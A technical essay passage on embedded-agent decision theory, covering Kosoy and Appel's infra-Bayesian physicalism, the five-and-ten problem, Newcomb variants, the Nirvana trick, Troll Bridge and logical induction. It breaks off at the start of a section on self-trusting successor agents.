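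Let $\Theta$ be the belief, *y* a computational universe and *x* a physical state. A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions. First, the true computational universe *y* must always belong to $\alpha$. Second, for every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, if we replace each *y* by $s(y)$, delete the cases in which $s(y)$ falls outside $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$, the result must belong to $\Theta$. In other words, the belief must still allow the outcome after any change to the mathematics that makes no physical difference.

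The smallest example has one program with a one-bit output and one lamp. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

| How the lamp works | Chance it is on if the output is 0 | Chance it is on if the output is 1 | Probability that the world runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It ignores the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| It depends partly on the output | 0.3 | 0.8 | At least 0.5 |

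When the lamp shows the output and the output is 0, the lamp is off. If $\alpha$ contained both outputs, we could change the 0 to a 1 and leave the lamp off. The hypothesis rules this out, so $\alpha$ can contain only the actual output, and the program must be running. When the lamp does not depend on the output, the hypothesis allows the same change, so the program need not be running.

For the lamp that depends partly on the output, the two distributions overlap. Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.2. This common part adds up to 0.5, which is the highest probability that the program is not running. The lamp behaves as if it lit at random half the time and showed the output the other half. Kosoy and Appel prove the general formula:

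$$\max P(\text{program not running})=1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1)$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions of physical states for the two outputs, and $d_{TV}$, their total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

This construction fails with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain that the program outputs 1 and that the output doesn't affect the lamp. Changing the 1 to a 0 gives a situation that the hypothesis excludes, so the transform wrongly counts the program as running. Even if the agent assigns each output a probability of one half, the program counts as running with probability at least one half. In a comment on the 2021 post, Kosoy wrote that with Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program is always running. The physicalist theory therefore needed the sets of distributions that she and Appel had developed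 for Cartesian agents.

She also thinks this need was predictable, because an agent that is part of the world cannot have a full description of it and so always faces a nonrealizable problem. On that reasoning, someone who had started with embedded agents would have needed a similar tool. Starting with Cartesian agents let Kosoy and Appel develop the tool in a simpler setting, but it may not have been the only way to find it.

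### How an agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, a program *G* that takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. To find itself in a hypothetical world, it checks which inputs the world runs *G* on. For example, to tell whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red lamp, the robot compares how the world would look if *G* returned L when given a view of a red lamp with how it would look if *G* returned R. If the arm ends up in different places, the world runs *G* on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see red. If *G*'s output makes no difference to the world for any input, the robot does not exist there and can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

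As in Bensinger's proposal, death needs no special symbol, because the world runs *G* on no further inputs after an anvil crushes the circuit board. The second board behind the wall is also easier to handle. Two boards that run the same program on the same history carry out a single computation, so the number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, contains more copies of a program than an ordinary one.

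The towel over the camera is also less of a problem. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis that changes the laws of physics when all the pixels go black is longer than ordinary physics by roughly the length of the agent's source code, rather than by only twenty bits. Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to learn faster because their hypotheses need no bridge rules, but they have not proved this.

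### Choosing a policy

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which *G* acts as the policy prescribes, and then takes the highest expected loss:

$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(y,\alpha)\big],\qquad \theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\text{ and consistent with }\pi$$

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest $L(\pi)$. If it has several hypotheses, it transforms each one separately and averages the results using their prior weights. The calculation compares whole policies in advance, so the agent never needs the update rule. Kosoy told Filan that evidence still matters in practice, since only some hypotheses affect what the best policy does after a given history.

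Kosoy and Appel found that "consistent with the policy" needed a careful definition. Somebody could run *G* on a made-up history, with false memories of presses that the robot would never have made. An agent that took responsibility for its actions in such simulations could never trust its memory, and so could not learn. The policy therefore has to match *G* only on histories the world built up step by step, by running *G* on each earlier part. The agent also has a computer for running experiments, and the requirement applies only while that computer gives correct answers.

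Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, and it sets aside some of the problems that led people to reject the boundary. For example, Bensinger described an agent that tampers with its own memory. A physicalist agent can represent this tampering as an event in the world, but Ogren notes that formal guarantees and learning still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. The theory also keeps fixed sets of actions and observations, as the inputs and outputs of *G*, though it no longer assumes that these mark a division in the physical world.

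### Goals about computations

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on *y* and $\alpha$, that is, on which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent can want the world to run its own source code on a history in which it takes a pleasant bath. Soares's diamond-making agent can want the world to run a simulation of a chosen theory of physics containing a lot of diamond. The designers have to choose that theory, but the agent's goal doesn't change when it discovers that real physics is different. Kosoy and Appel have not worked out how to specify such a goal when the chosen theory involves chance.

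"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" considers losses that depend directly on the physical state and rejects them. Such a loss would need rules for finding diamonds or paperclips among particles, and those rules would bring back the problem of Cartesian privilege. With the rules already included, a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles once all paperclips are red would be only slightly longer than ordinary physics.

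This choice means the agent must value a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. For example, it cannot prefer a classical universe containing a simulation of a quantum one to a quantum universe containing a simulation of a classical one. Kosoy told Filan that some people may find this liberating and others objectionable. A practical advantage is that physicalist agents with different senses can still have the same goal.

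### Cartesian agents as a special case

Kosoy and Appel also tested whether their theory agrees with the Cartesian one when there really is a boundary between agent and environment. They translated a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one and applied the bridge transform. For a selfish agent, every policy has exactly the same loss as in the Cartesian theory. In the example with the uncertain left button, the robot still presses right.

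This supports the prediction that the final theory will extend the Cartesian one, but the proof assumes that the world never runs the agent's program on histories that don't occur. If a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that doesn't occur, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experience as its own, so the two theories disagree. If the agent has a computer, the other programs that computer runs must also be independent of the agent's own.

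A Cartesian agent could in principle imitate a selfish physicalist one by adopting an unusual prior, but the definition of that prior contains the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent therefore gives physicalism very little initial weight and needs a great deal of data to learn it, and that the same holds for a physicalist agent learning the Cartesian view. Wyeth found that a fixed amount of evidence can take an agent from separate mixtures to a joint one, whereas here the amount needed can grow with the agent's complexity.

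### Reused, replaced and invented

| Part of the theory | In the Cartesian version | In the physicalist version |
|---|---|---|
| Form of beliefs | Convex sets of distributions | Reused; probabilities may add up to less than 1 |
| Decision rule | Best worst case | Reused, with losses |
| Prior | Favours simple hypotheses | Idea reused; no standard prior defined in 2021 |
| Update rule | Needed to keep to a plan | Not used, because the agent compares whole policies |
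| Hypotheses | Sets of environments that turn actions into observations | Replaced by joint beliefs about computations and physics |
| Goals | About histories of actions and observations | Replaced by goals about computations |
| Place of the agent | Assumed | Invented: the bridge transform and the search for *G* |
| Evaluating other policies | Put the policy into the environment | Method of restricting beliefs reused; conditions on memory and the computer invented |
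| Regret bounds | Proved for some classes | None |

Kosoy and Appel reused the parts of infra-Bayesian theory that describe how to hold beliefs and choose under uncertainty, and replaced or invented the parts that concern what the beliefs and goals are about. Bensinger likewise faulted AIXI for what its hypotheses describe.

The physicalist version also has no ideal agent. Instead, Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a randomly chosen policy does at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. They expect agents with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist but have not proved it.

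They admit that most of the justification for the bridge transform comes from its pleasing mathematical properties. For example, applying it a second time adds no new information. According to Ogren, nobody has yet listed reasonable requirements that only one such transform satisfies.

### The monotonicity principle

The lamp that ignores the output shows that the agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that one is not. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world might leave out finer detail, and programs might be running in that detail. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about this and judges by the worst case. If it would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program is running, and nothing the agent does can change that.

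The only goals that can guide such an agent are those on which running more computations is never worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrated it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the agent dislikes the red room and likes the green one, and its designers give it the losses in the middle column:

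| Where the world runs the agent | Intended loss | Loss that affects its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red room only | 1 | 1 |
| Green room only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each number in the last column is the highest intended loss among the cases in which the world runs at least that much. The designers wanted the agent to prefer not existing to being in the red room, but it is indifferent between them. Whatever the intended losses were, the agent would still rank not existing as at least as bad as everything else.

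It follows that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, that extra copies of it are never bad, and that no world is worse than nothing. A commenter asked how the theory could describe people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she did not know. About a year later she called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

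In 2021 she and Appel had thought it most plausible that people are not perfect physicalists, and suggested that someone who seems to prefer death may really be expecting some kind of afterlife. They thought the damage might be limited for AI. An AI that learned a person's goals and then applied the principle would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or if it created several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. They thought it would rarely have a reason to create such worlds. This is somewhat reassuring about typical cases, but an AI that can't understand the wish to prevent suffering has missed a large part of what people want.

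### The repair and what it costs

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle. Ogren, who credits her with all the mathematics, published a full account in April 2025. The new version, the conservative bridge transform, keeps only the cases in which the world runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows. It then adds every change to the mathematics that would make no difference to the physical world. A program therefore counts as not running unless the hypothesis requires it to run. When the lamp does not depend on the program's output, the agent is now certain that the program is not running, and it can have a goal that the program not run.

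Ogren proves that the results are still coherent. The new transform turns any starting belief into one under which a program's output is known only if the world runs the program. If the output of one program settles whether another runs, the first must be running too. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about its best-off copy.

Under the original transform, more information could only narrow down what might be running. The repair gives up this property. Ogren gives a counterexample with one physical state and one program that has two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output is certain that the program is not running, but if its hypothesis specifies the output, it is certain that the program is running. Learning a purely mathematical fact can therefore reverse the agent's belief about the physical world.

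This may be less strange than it sounds. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel pointed out, about a similar case, that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the world then contains a record of that fact. But they also rejected a way of avoiding monotonicity that closely resembles the later repair, calling it "cheap" because it lost this property. They expected the loss to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way. The later version adds a step that makes its results coherent, but nobody has shown whether it avoids that damage. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one isn't, and that this limits the guarantees one can hope for.

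### What a physicalist agent can learn

Kosoy holds that an agent cannot, in general, learn which hypothesis about the physical world is true, because the world may contain traps. In the two rooms where the first press fixes the robot's reward forever, the robot can find out which room it is in only by pressing, and a wrong press cannot be undone. Mathematics has no such traps, because a robot that runs a program to find out its output loses only time if it dislikes the answer, provided that running the program has no harmful side effects.

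She has therefore proposed a definition of learning in which the agent learns about computations. The agent has a simulator that runs programs, a learner that decides which ones to run, and a controller that interacts with the outside world. During training, the learner exchanges messages only with the simulator, and at the end it writes a program for the controller. The agent learns successfully if, as training gets longer, its losses approach those of the best program it could have written.

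Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the room where it should press left first, and 0.2 to the room where it should press right first. The robot cannot find out which room it is in by computing more. It can work out that pressing left earns an average reward of 0.8 and pressing right 0.2, though this may be hard when the rooms are complicated. Kosoy writes that learning mathematics in this way brings the agent close to Bayesian planning with its prior about the physical world. So the standard for the physical world is again good performance on average over a prior, which Kosoy had criticised as a standard for AIXI.

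The definition also has to handle a problem that doesn't arise for a single Cartesian learner. A learner often has to choose its experiments at random, because otherwise the worst case is a world where exactly the experiments it chooses give misleading results. But if there are very many copies of the learner, some of them will have even an unlikely run of bad luck. Kosoy's definition therefore allows an agent to have a higher loss if its choices are close to those of an agent with a low loss.

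During training, the definition ignores the side effects of running programs, such as the heat in Soares's Heating Up game. Kosoy argues that training is fairly safe because the learner sees nothing of the outside world, and that the definition does count the effects of the controller's program afterwards. Even so, ignoring side effects separates the learner's computing from the rest of the world, much as AIXI's private tape does. This assumption applies only to training, and the theorist can see exactly where it comes in.

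### Whether the regret guarantees have counterparts

Nobody has proved a regret bound for physicalist agents except in cases translated from the Cartesian theory. If every hypothesis is a translation of a Cartesian one, each policy has the same loss as before, so an existing bound still holds. But those hypotheses have the boundary between agent and environment built in, so this result doesn't establish a bound for a world without one.

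As of 2021, Kosoy and Appel had established only the theory's basic mathematical properties. Kosoy told Filan that some very simple bounds should be provable. If the agent can, without loss, do an experiment that reveals which world it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation it can run without loss. These conditions rule out traps, as many Cartesian regret bounds do.

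Over the next year she worked mostly on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, which are Cartesian problems like the one with two buttons, and made little progress on the open problems of the physicalist theory. In 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Researchers still have to define a form of physicalist regret that an agent could keep low before they can prove bounds on it.

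Learning theorists studying Cartesian agents first proved bounds for simple classes of environments, such as those with few states. Kosoy and Appel suggested looking for physicalist examples that would serve the same purpose, perhaps worlds that change step by step according to the outputs of programs.

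## Whether an embedded agent has a best decision to find

A regret bound presupposes that some policy is best. A Cartesian agent has a best action because its environment is a function from actions to rewards. An embedded agent has no such function, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take, given how it is built.

### The five-and-ten problem

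Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A Cartesian agent that knows the two payoffs takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about its own source code. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, it gives the ten a probability of zero. The usual way to calculate what the ten would bring is to condition on taking it, which now means dividing by zero:

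$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{ten})=\frac{P(\text{outcome and ten})}{P(\text{ten})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities avoids the division but has a stranger problem. Let *A* be the bill the agent takes and *U* the amount it receives. The universe is a program that sets *U* equal to *A*. The agent is a program that spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches long enough, it always takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten.

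The sentence responsible is

$$P:\quad (A=5\to U=5)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10\to U=0)$$

Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and takes the five, since 5 is more than 0. It gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. This argument relies only on the two programs, which the agent can read, so its own proof system can carry out the argument.

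That seems to leave open whether *P* has a proof at all. Löb's theorem, from 1955, closes the gap. With $\Box$ for "there is a proof that", it is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

If the system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. Because the agent doesn't take the ten, any statement of the form "if the agent takes the ten, then X" is true. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

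They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five if its search succeeds and the ten only by default. If the agent instead looked for proofs about both bills and took the better one, its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. The straightforward proofs are short in a universe this simple, so the agent might well find them first and take the ten, but that would be luck, and in a more complicated universe it could find other proofs first.

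### Newcomb's problem

The difficulty is easier to see when something else reasons about the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega presents the agent with two boxes. An open box holds 1,000 dollars. A closed box holds a million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Omega makes its prediction before the agent chooses.

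Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about. The choice can't change what is in the closed box. If *q* is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the agent takes both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes, then

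$$V(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad V(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)+1{,}000$$

At *p* = 0.99 these come to 990,000 and 11,000. Taking one box is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so Omega only needs to predict slightly better than chance.

AIXI's usual formula counts as causal, whereas joint AIXI reasons evidentially. But if the game repeats, AIXI may have little difficulty with this version of Newcomb's problem. The money arrives after the action, so a short program that pays a million for one box and 1,000 for both fits the record perfectly. If AIXI has tried both options, it can learn from this program to take one box without any concept of being predicted.

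Making both boxes transparent removes this way out, because the agent sees the effect of the prediction before it acts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that it is then rational to take both, since this guarantees 1,000 dollars more than taking one. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the same figures that taking one box is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. Although they agree with Schwarz about every payoff, they disagree with him about what a best decision is.

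### An agent whose code is open to inspection

In Newcomb's problem, Omega cares only about what the agent will do, but Soares constructed a game in which Omega also cares how the agent's program is written. The game lasts five steps in a small simulated world with two squares. A robot called Rob starts on the left with cargo worth 1 dollar, and Omega stands on the right with cargo worth 100 dollars. Omega will drop its cargo at the third step if Rob has committed itself to dropping its own. Rob's program is too big for Omega to simulate, so Omega checks that the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a short program that plainly drops the cargo on the next turn and then waits.

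A simple robot with the right moves hard-coded gets the 100 dollars. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, never does, no matter how large it is or how often it plays. It chooses only what goes into its output register, but Omega looks at registers that AIXItl's own program occupies at every step. Two robots could make the same moves and receive different rewards, so no function from moves to rewards describes this game.

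To get around this, one commenter proposed that the robot back up AIXItl, let AIXItl output a whole program instead of a single move, run that program to the end, and then restore AIXItl from the backup. The proposal resembles Wyeth's suggestion that some of an agent's actions should select computations. The scheme looks as if it could win, because Omega inspects only eight registers and lets the last one pass control to code stored elsewhere. But an Omega that wanted the register holding the backup would defeat it.

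Soares had considered the simpler idea of connecting AIXItl's output directly to its source code. He objected that the result is no longer AIXItl after its first step, so the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. Nobody could say whether its successor would still have a model of its environment. Another commenter thought the test unfair, since people can't rewrite their brains on request either. Soares replied that an ideal agent should still be able to win.

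### The missing account of "what if"

Demski and Garrabrant trace such cases to one gap in the theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were otherwise. Every decision depends on counterfactuals about the agent's own actions. In the Cartesian model, the function from actions to rewards supplies them, so the problem doesn't show. Ordinary counterfactuals change some fact and keep logic as it is, but an embedded agent that can prove what it will do has to reason sensibly about doing something else, which is logically impossible. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not allow for this.

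This diagnosis covers a lot, but it is not yet a theory. The only standard for a correct counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem is that it should recommend taking the ten, which we already knew was the right choice. A critic can also object that the problem only affects agents that decide by searching for proofs, and that an agent that learns by trial would have taken a ten at some point and noticed that it was better. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that expects an action to turn out badly avoids it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the expectation. The reluctant swimmer shows that this can happen without any proofs, since it stays ashore and never learns that it would have swum.

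### Actions, policies and designs

Wyeth thinks many of these disputes conflate different questions. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he separates the questions by how much of the agent the world can respond to.

| Theory | What it chooses | What the world can respond to | General solution, in Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | An action | What the agent does | Arguably AIXI |
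| Policy theory | A policy | Also what the agent would do in other situations | None |
| Agent theory | The design of a physical agent | Anything about the agent | None |

Newcomb's problem belongs to policy theory, and Soares's game belongs to agent theory. On this view, asking whether causal or evidential decision theory is better is like asking whether either is better than a theory of embedded agents, because the answer depends on which assumptions hold.

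Wyeth doubts that agent theory has a general solution, because the best thing to build depends on the universe. It may be a boat if the world is about to flood, but averaged over all universes, it may be best to build nothing. He would therefore begin with action theory, whose assumptions he expects to hold well enough most of the time in universes like ours, and correct it where they fail. If an adversary might read an agent's code, he would have security engineers and cryptographers keep the code secret.

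The boat argument is weaker than it looks, because AIXI, too, is best only on average over a prior. Orseau and Ring's model already defines a best initial state for a physical agent relative to a prior over universes. Wyeth needs to show that no such prior gives an informative answer. His evidence is that their definition hasn't led to any approximate algorithms, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

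For predictors that merely run the agent's code, Wyeth thinks causal reasoning is enough. He would take one box in Newcomb's problem because he might be inside Omega's simulation. Suppose he thinks this has a probability of one half. If he is in the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put a million in the real box. If he isn't, it costs him 1,000. The expected gain is

$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=499{,}500$$

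This argument works only if the simulated Wyeth cares what the real one receives. AIXI maximizes the reward from its own channel, so a simulated AIXI that expected Omega to switch it off after the choice would have no reason to choose what benefits the real one. As Wyeth says, the argument also fails if Omega can read his choice from his neurons without simulating him.

The five-and-ten problem fits awkwardly into this scheme. The outcome depends only on which bill the agent takes, so the problem belongs to action theory, where the answer is trivially the ten. The difficulty comes entirely from the agent's knowledge of itself. Wyeth can avoid it by keeping AIXI's actions as free inputs, but his self-reflective AIXI predicts its own actions and may undervalue those it doesn't take.

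### Demski against the peaceful settlement

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the view that causal and evidential theories are compatible with their rivals because the former are about actions and the latter about policies. He names Wyeth's distinction as one version of this view. Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from situations to actions, where a situation consists of the agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions. A decision problem is then a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a course of events and a utility. What it returns may depend on what the procedure would choose in several situations, including some that never arise.

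This lets Demski separate defective problems from legitimate ones. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. A causal decision theorist smokes. But if everyone who uses this procedure smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, smoking is no longer a sign of cancer among them, and the problem's statistics are false for the agent who is supposed to rely on them. Demski calls such a problem miscalibrated. The problem with transparent boxes passes his test, because we can calculate what happens when any procedure is put into it.

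If we accept these definitions and judge procedures by their average results, taking one box is better. So is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Demski adds that an agent is something whose many decisions serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. An agent that takes both transparent boxes when it sees money in them works against its own interests, because Omega leaves the large box empty for agents that would do this.

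He concedes that the updateless theory has a drawback, which is that it needs a prior as well as the agent's present beliefs, while causal and evidential theories need only the beliefs. It is unclear what a real agent's prior is, or which mathematical truths it should already contain. This is a small problem for AIXI, which comes with a prior. Demski also describes a stricter kind of calibration, in which the agent must give the right probability to existing only in Omega's imagination. This is very close to Wyeth's reasoning about simulations, and Demski could imagine concluding that the two kinds of calibration cover the same problems.

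His definition gives the theorist a function from decision procedures to results, which restores the arg max, now taken over procedures. But Demski stipulates that a decision problem can't read the procedure's source code, so Soares's game is not a decision problem in this sense. Demski has therefore defended a best policy against Wyeth, but whether there is a best design remains open.

### Prediction with the channel left in place

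Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism, her worst-case theory of decision, solves a very large class of these problems in a completely formal way. The theory keeps the channel of actions and observations. An agent can't predict a predictor that simulates it, so it has Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's hypothesis is a set containing two ordinary Cartesian environments, one in which Omega has predicted one box and another in which Omega has predicted both.

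What makes this work is a rule for false predictions. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis gives it an infinite reward:

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes the closed box alone. If the two infinite entries held the amounts actually in the boxes, 1,001,000 and 0, the worst case would be 0 for taking the closed box alone and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both. The agent never sees the rule contradicted, because Omega is always right. The infinite rewards affect the choice only by removing the impossible cases from the minimum.

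Kosoy introduced the device ad hoc, but she and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choices, and the empty set directly represents that the hypothesis rules the event out. A large finite reward would not always be enough. If Omega's prediction is tested only once in a million plays, a wrong prediction could hurt the agent in every play, while the agent would almost never receive the reward.

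*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction for readers put off by the mathematics, calls this the Nirvana trick. A reader objected that it looked like evidential decision theory in disguise. The reply conceded this for Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where the two differ. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails it pays the agent a million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so causal and evidential reasoners both refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies. A false prediction would come to light on heads, with probability one half, and half of infinity is still infinite, so only correct predictions count. A policy of paying is worth

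$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times 100=499{,}950$$

and refusing is worth 0.

The method can fail when the boxes are transparent. Suppose Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take it alone. The agent plans to do that, and to take both boxes if the large one is empty. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both on seeing the large box full, it leaves that box empty, so the agent never sees it full and the prediction is never tested. The agent then gets 1,000 dollars, which is the plan's worst case. A plan to always take both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first plan, even though it is better. In general, the method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. It succeeds in the variant where Omega's choice depends on what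 the agent would do on seeing the large box empty.

A little randomness fixes this. If the box is full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, a wrong prediction of greed has some chance of being exposed, which makes its expected reward infinite. The first plan is then worth 1,000,000, and always taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, or 11,000. Kosoy noted that an agent could supply the randomness by sometimes acting at random, as many learning algorithms already do. Another fix assigns infinitely small probabilities to the situations that never occur, but it makes the mathematics much harder. She found both "a little hacky", and suggested that one could instead accept the limit as a condition on which problems are fair.

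Her guarantee is that in repeated games, an agent whose prior includes the right hypothesis converges to the payoff of the updateless policy. The other two responses offer less, since they don't establish what the agent will learn to do. But every environment in the set still receives only actions from the agent, so her guarantee does not cover Soares's game unless those actions include choosing what the agent's registers contain.

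### Whether good behaviour is enough

The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise for an infra-Bayesian agent with a Cartesian boundary, because each environment specifies what would happen if the agent took the ten. Demski suspects that this avoids the question. In an online exchange with Kosoy, he raised a related problem called Troll Bridge. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if an inconsistency in the agent's logic leads it to cross. A proof-based agent concludes, by an argument from Löb's theorem, that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it stays put even though its logic is sound.

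Demski argued that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to "respect logic", that is, to assign probability one to what is provable and zero to contradictions, so it is unclear how to pose the Troll Bridge problem to them in an interesting form. The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a random experiment, but Demski thought this version was too different from the original.

Kosoy asked for a specific case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because of this. Demski didn't think he could produce one. He found it quite plausible that such learners handle Troll Bridge well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that makes them fail. But he objected that their success wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. A very capable learner presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, even if logic isn't an explicit part of its learning algorithm, and how that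 reasoning avoids the trap would still need explaining. He didn't claim that the explanation was likely to be necessary for making AI safe.

Kosoy thinks standards for belief should come from what helps an agent act well, so there is little reason to treat a problem as central if no agent does badly on it. That seems the better test for choosing between algorithms. It is less satisfying as a reply to the question of what it means for an action not taken to have been worse, because the Cartesian environments in her sets already assume an answer.

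Kosoy's physicalist theory assumes less. Its hypotheses cover every output that the agent's program might give, including those it doesn't give, so an agent can consider taking the ten even though its code determines that it will take the five. This provides at least a formal way to represent the impossible cases that Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of. Kosoy also suggested to Demski studying Troll Bridge in a logic built from infra-Bayesian beliefs, but she did not know what the result would be.

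## What each line of work has produced, and what limited time does to the choice

Demski objected that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to respect logic. Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI had already published an algorithm that learns to respect it, given enough time. That algorithm and some later theorems about trust are the main results that AIXI's critics can compare with the regret bounds from work on Cartesian agents.

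### Logical induction

An embedded agent is too small to work out everything that follows from what it knows, including what its own program will do next. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The statements can be about the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

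The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that otherwise a bookmaker could offer you bets that you would accept and be certain to lose money on. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that this assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. It is unclear what knowing the same amount means for facts that are hard to compute, because the bookmaker may have calculated for longer. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can take your money easily.

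*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each statement has a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the reasoner buys and sells shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that is quick to compute and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

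If the decimal digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner's price for the statement that the *n*th digit is a 7 has to settle near 10 cents. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell the reasoner one share for each digit. Over a thousand digits, the trader would collect 300 dollars and pay out about 100, and could continue forever.

Many other guarantees follow from the same criterion. A logical inductor learns patterns among statements, often long before it could check the statements, and it learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. In the limit, it dominates the universal prior.

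In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares logical induction with her metacognitive agents and makes four criticisms of it. Its guarantees are about beliefs, whereas she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. They also describe what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long it takes, partly because the algorithm learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of deciding which programs to run. The theory doesn't cover efficient computation. And a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

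Logical induction is a theory of belief and isn't meant to cover goals, so the criticism about speed is more damaging than the one about goals. The theory allows a trader to make a billion dollars from a logical inductor, as long as the trader's profits eventually stop growing. Demski and colleagues concede that the early beliefs "can be almost anything", so the theory doesn't protect an agent that has to act on them.

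### Agents that trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust its future versions. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them later.

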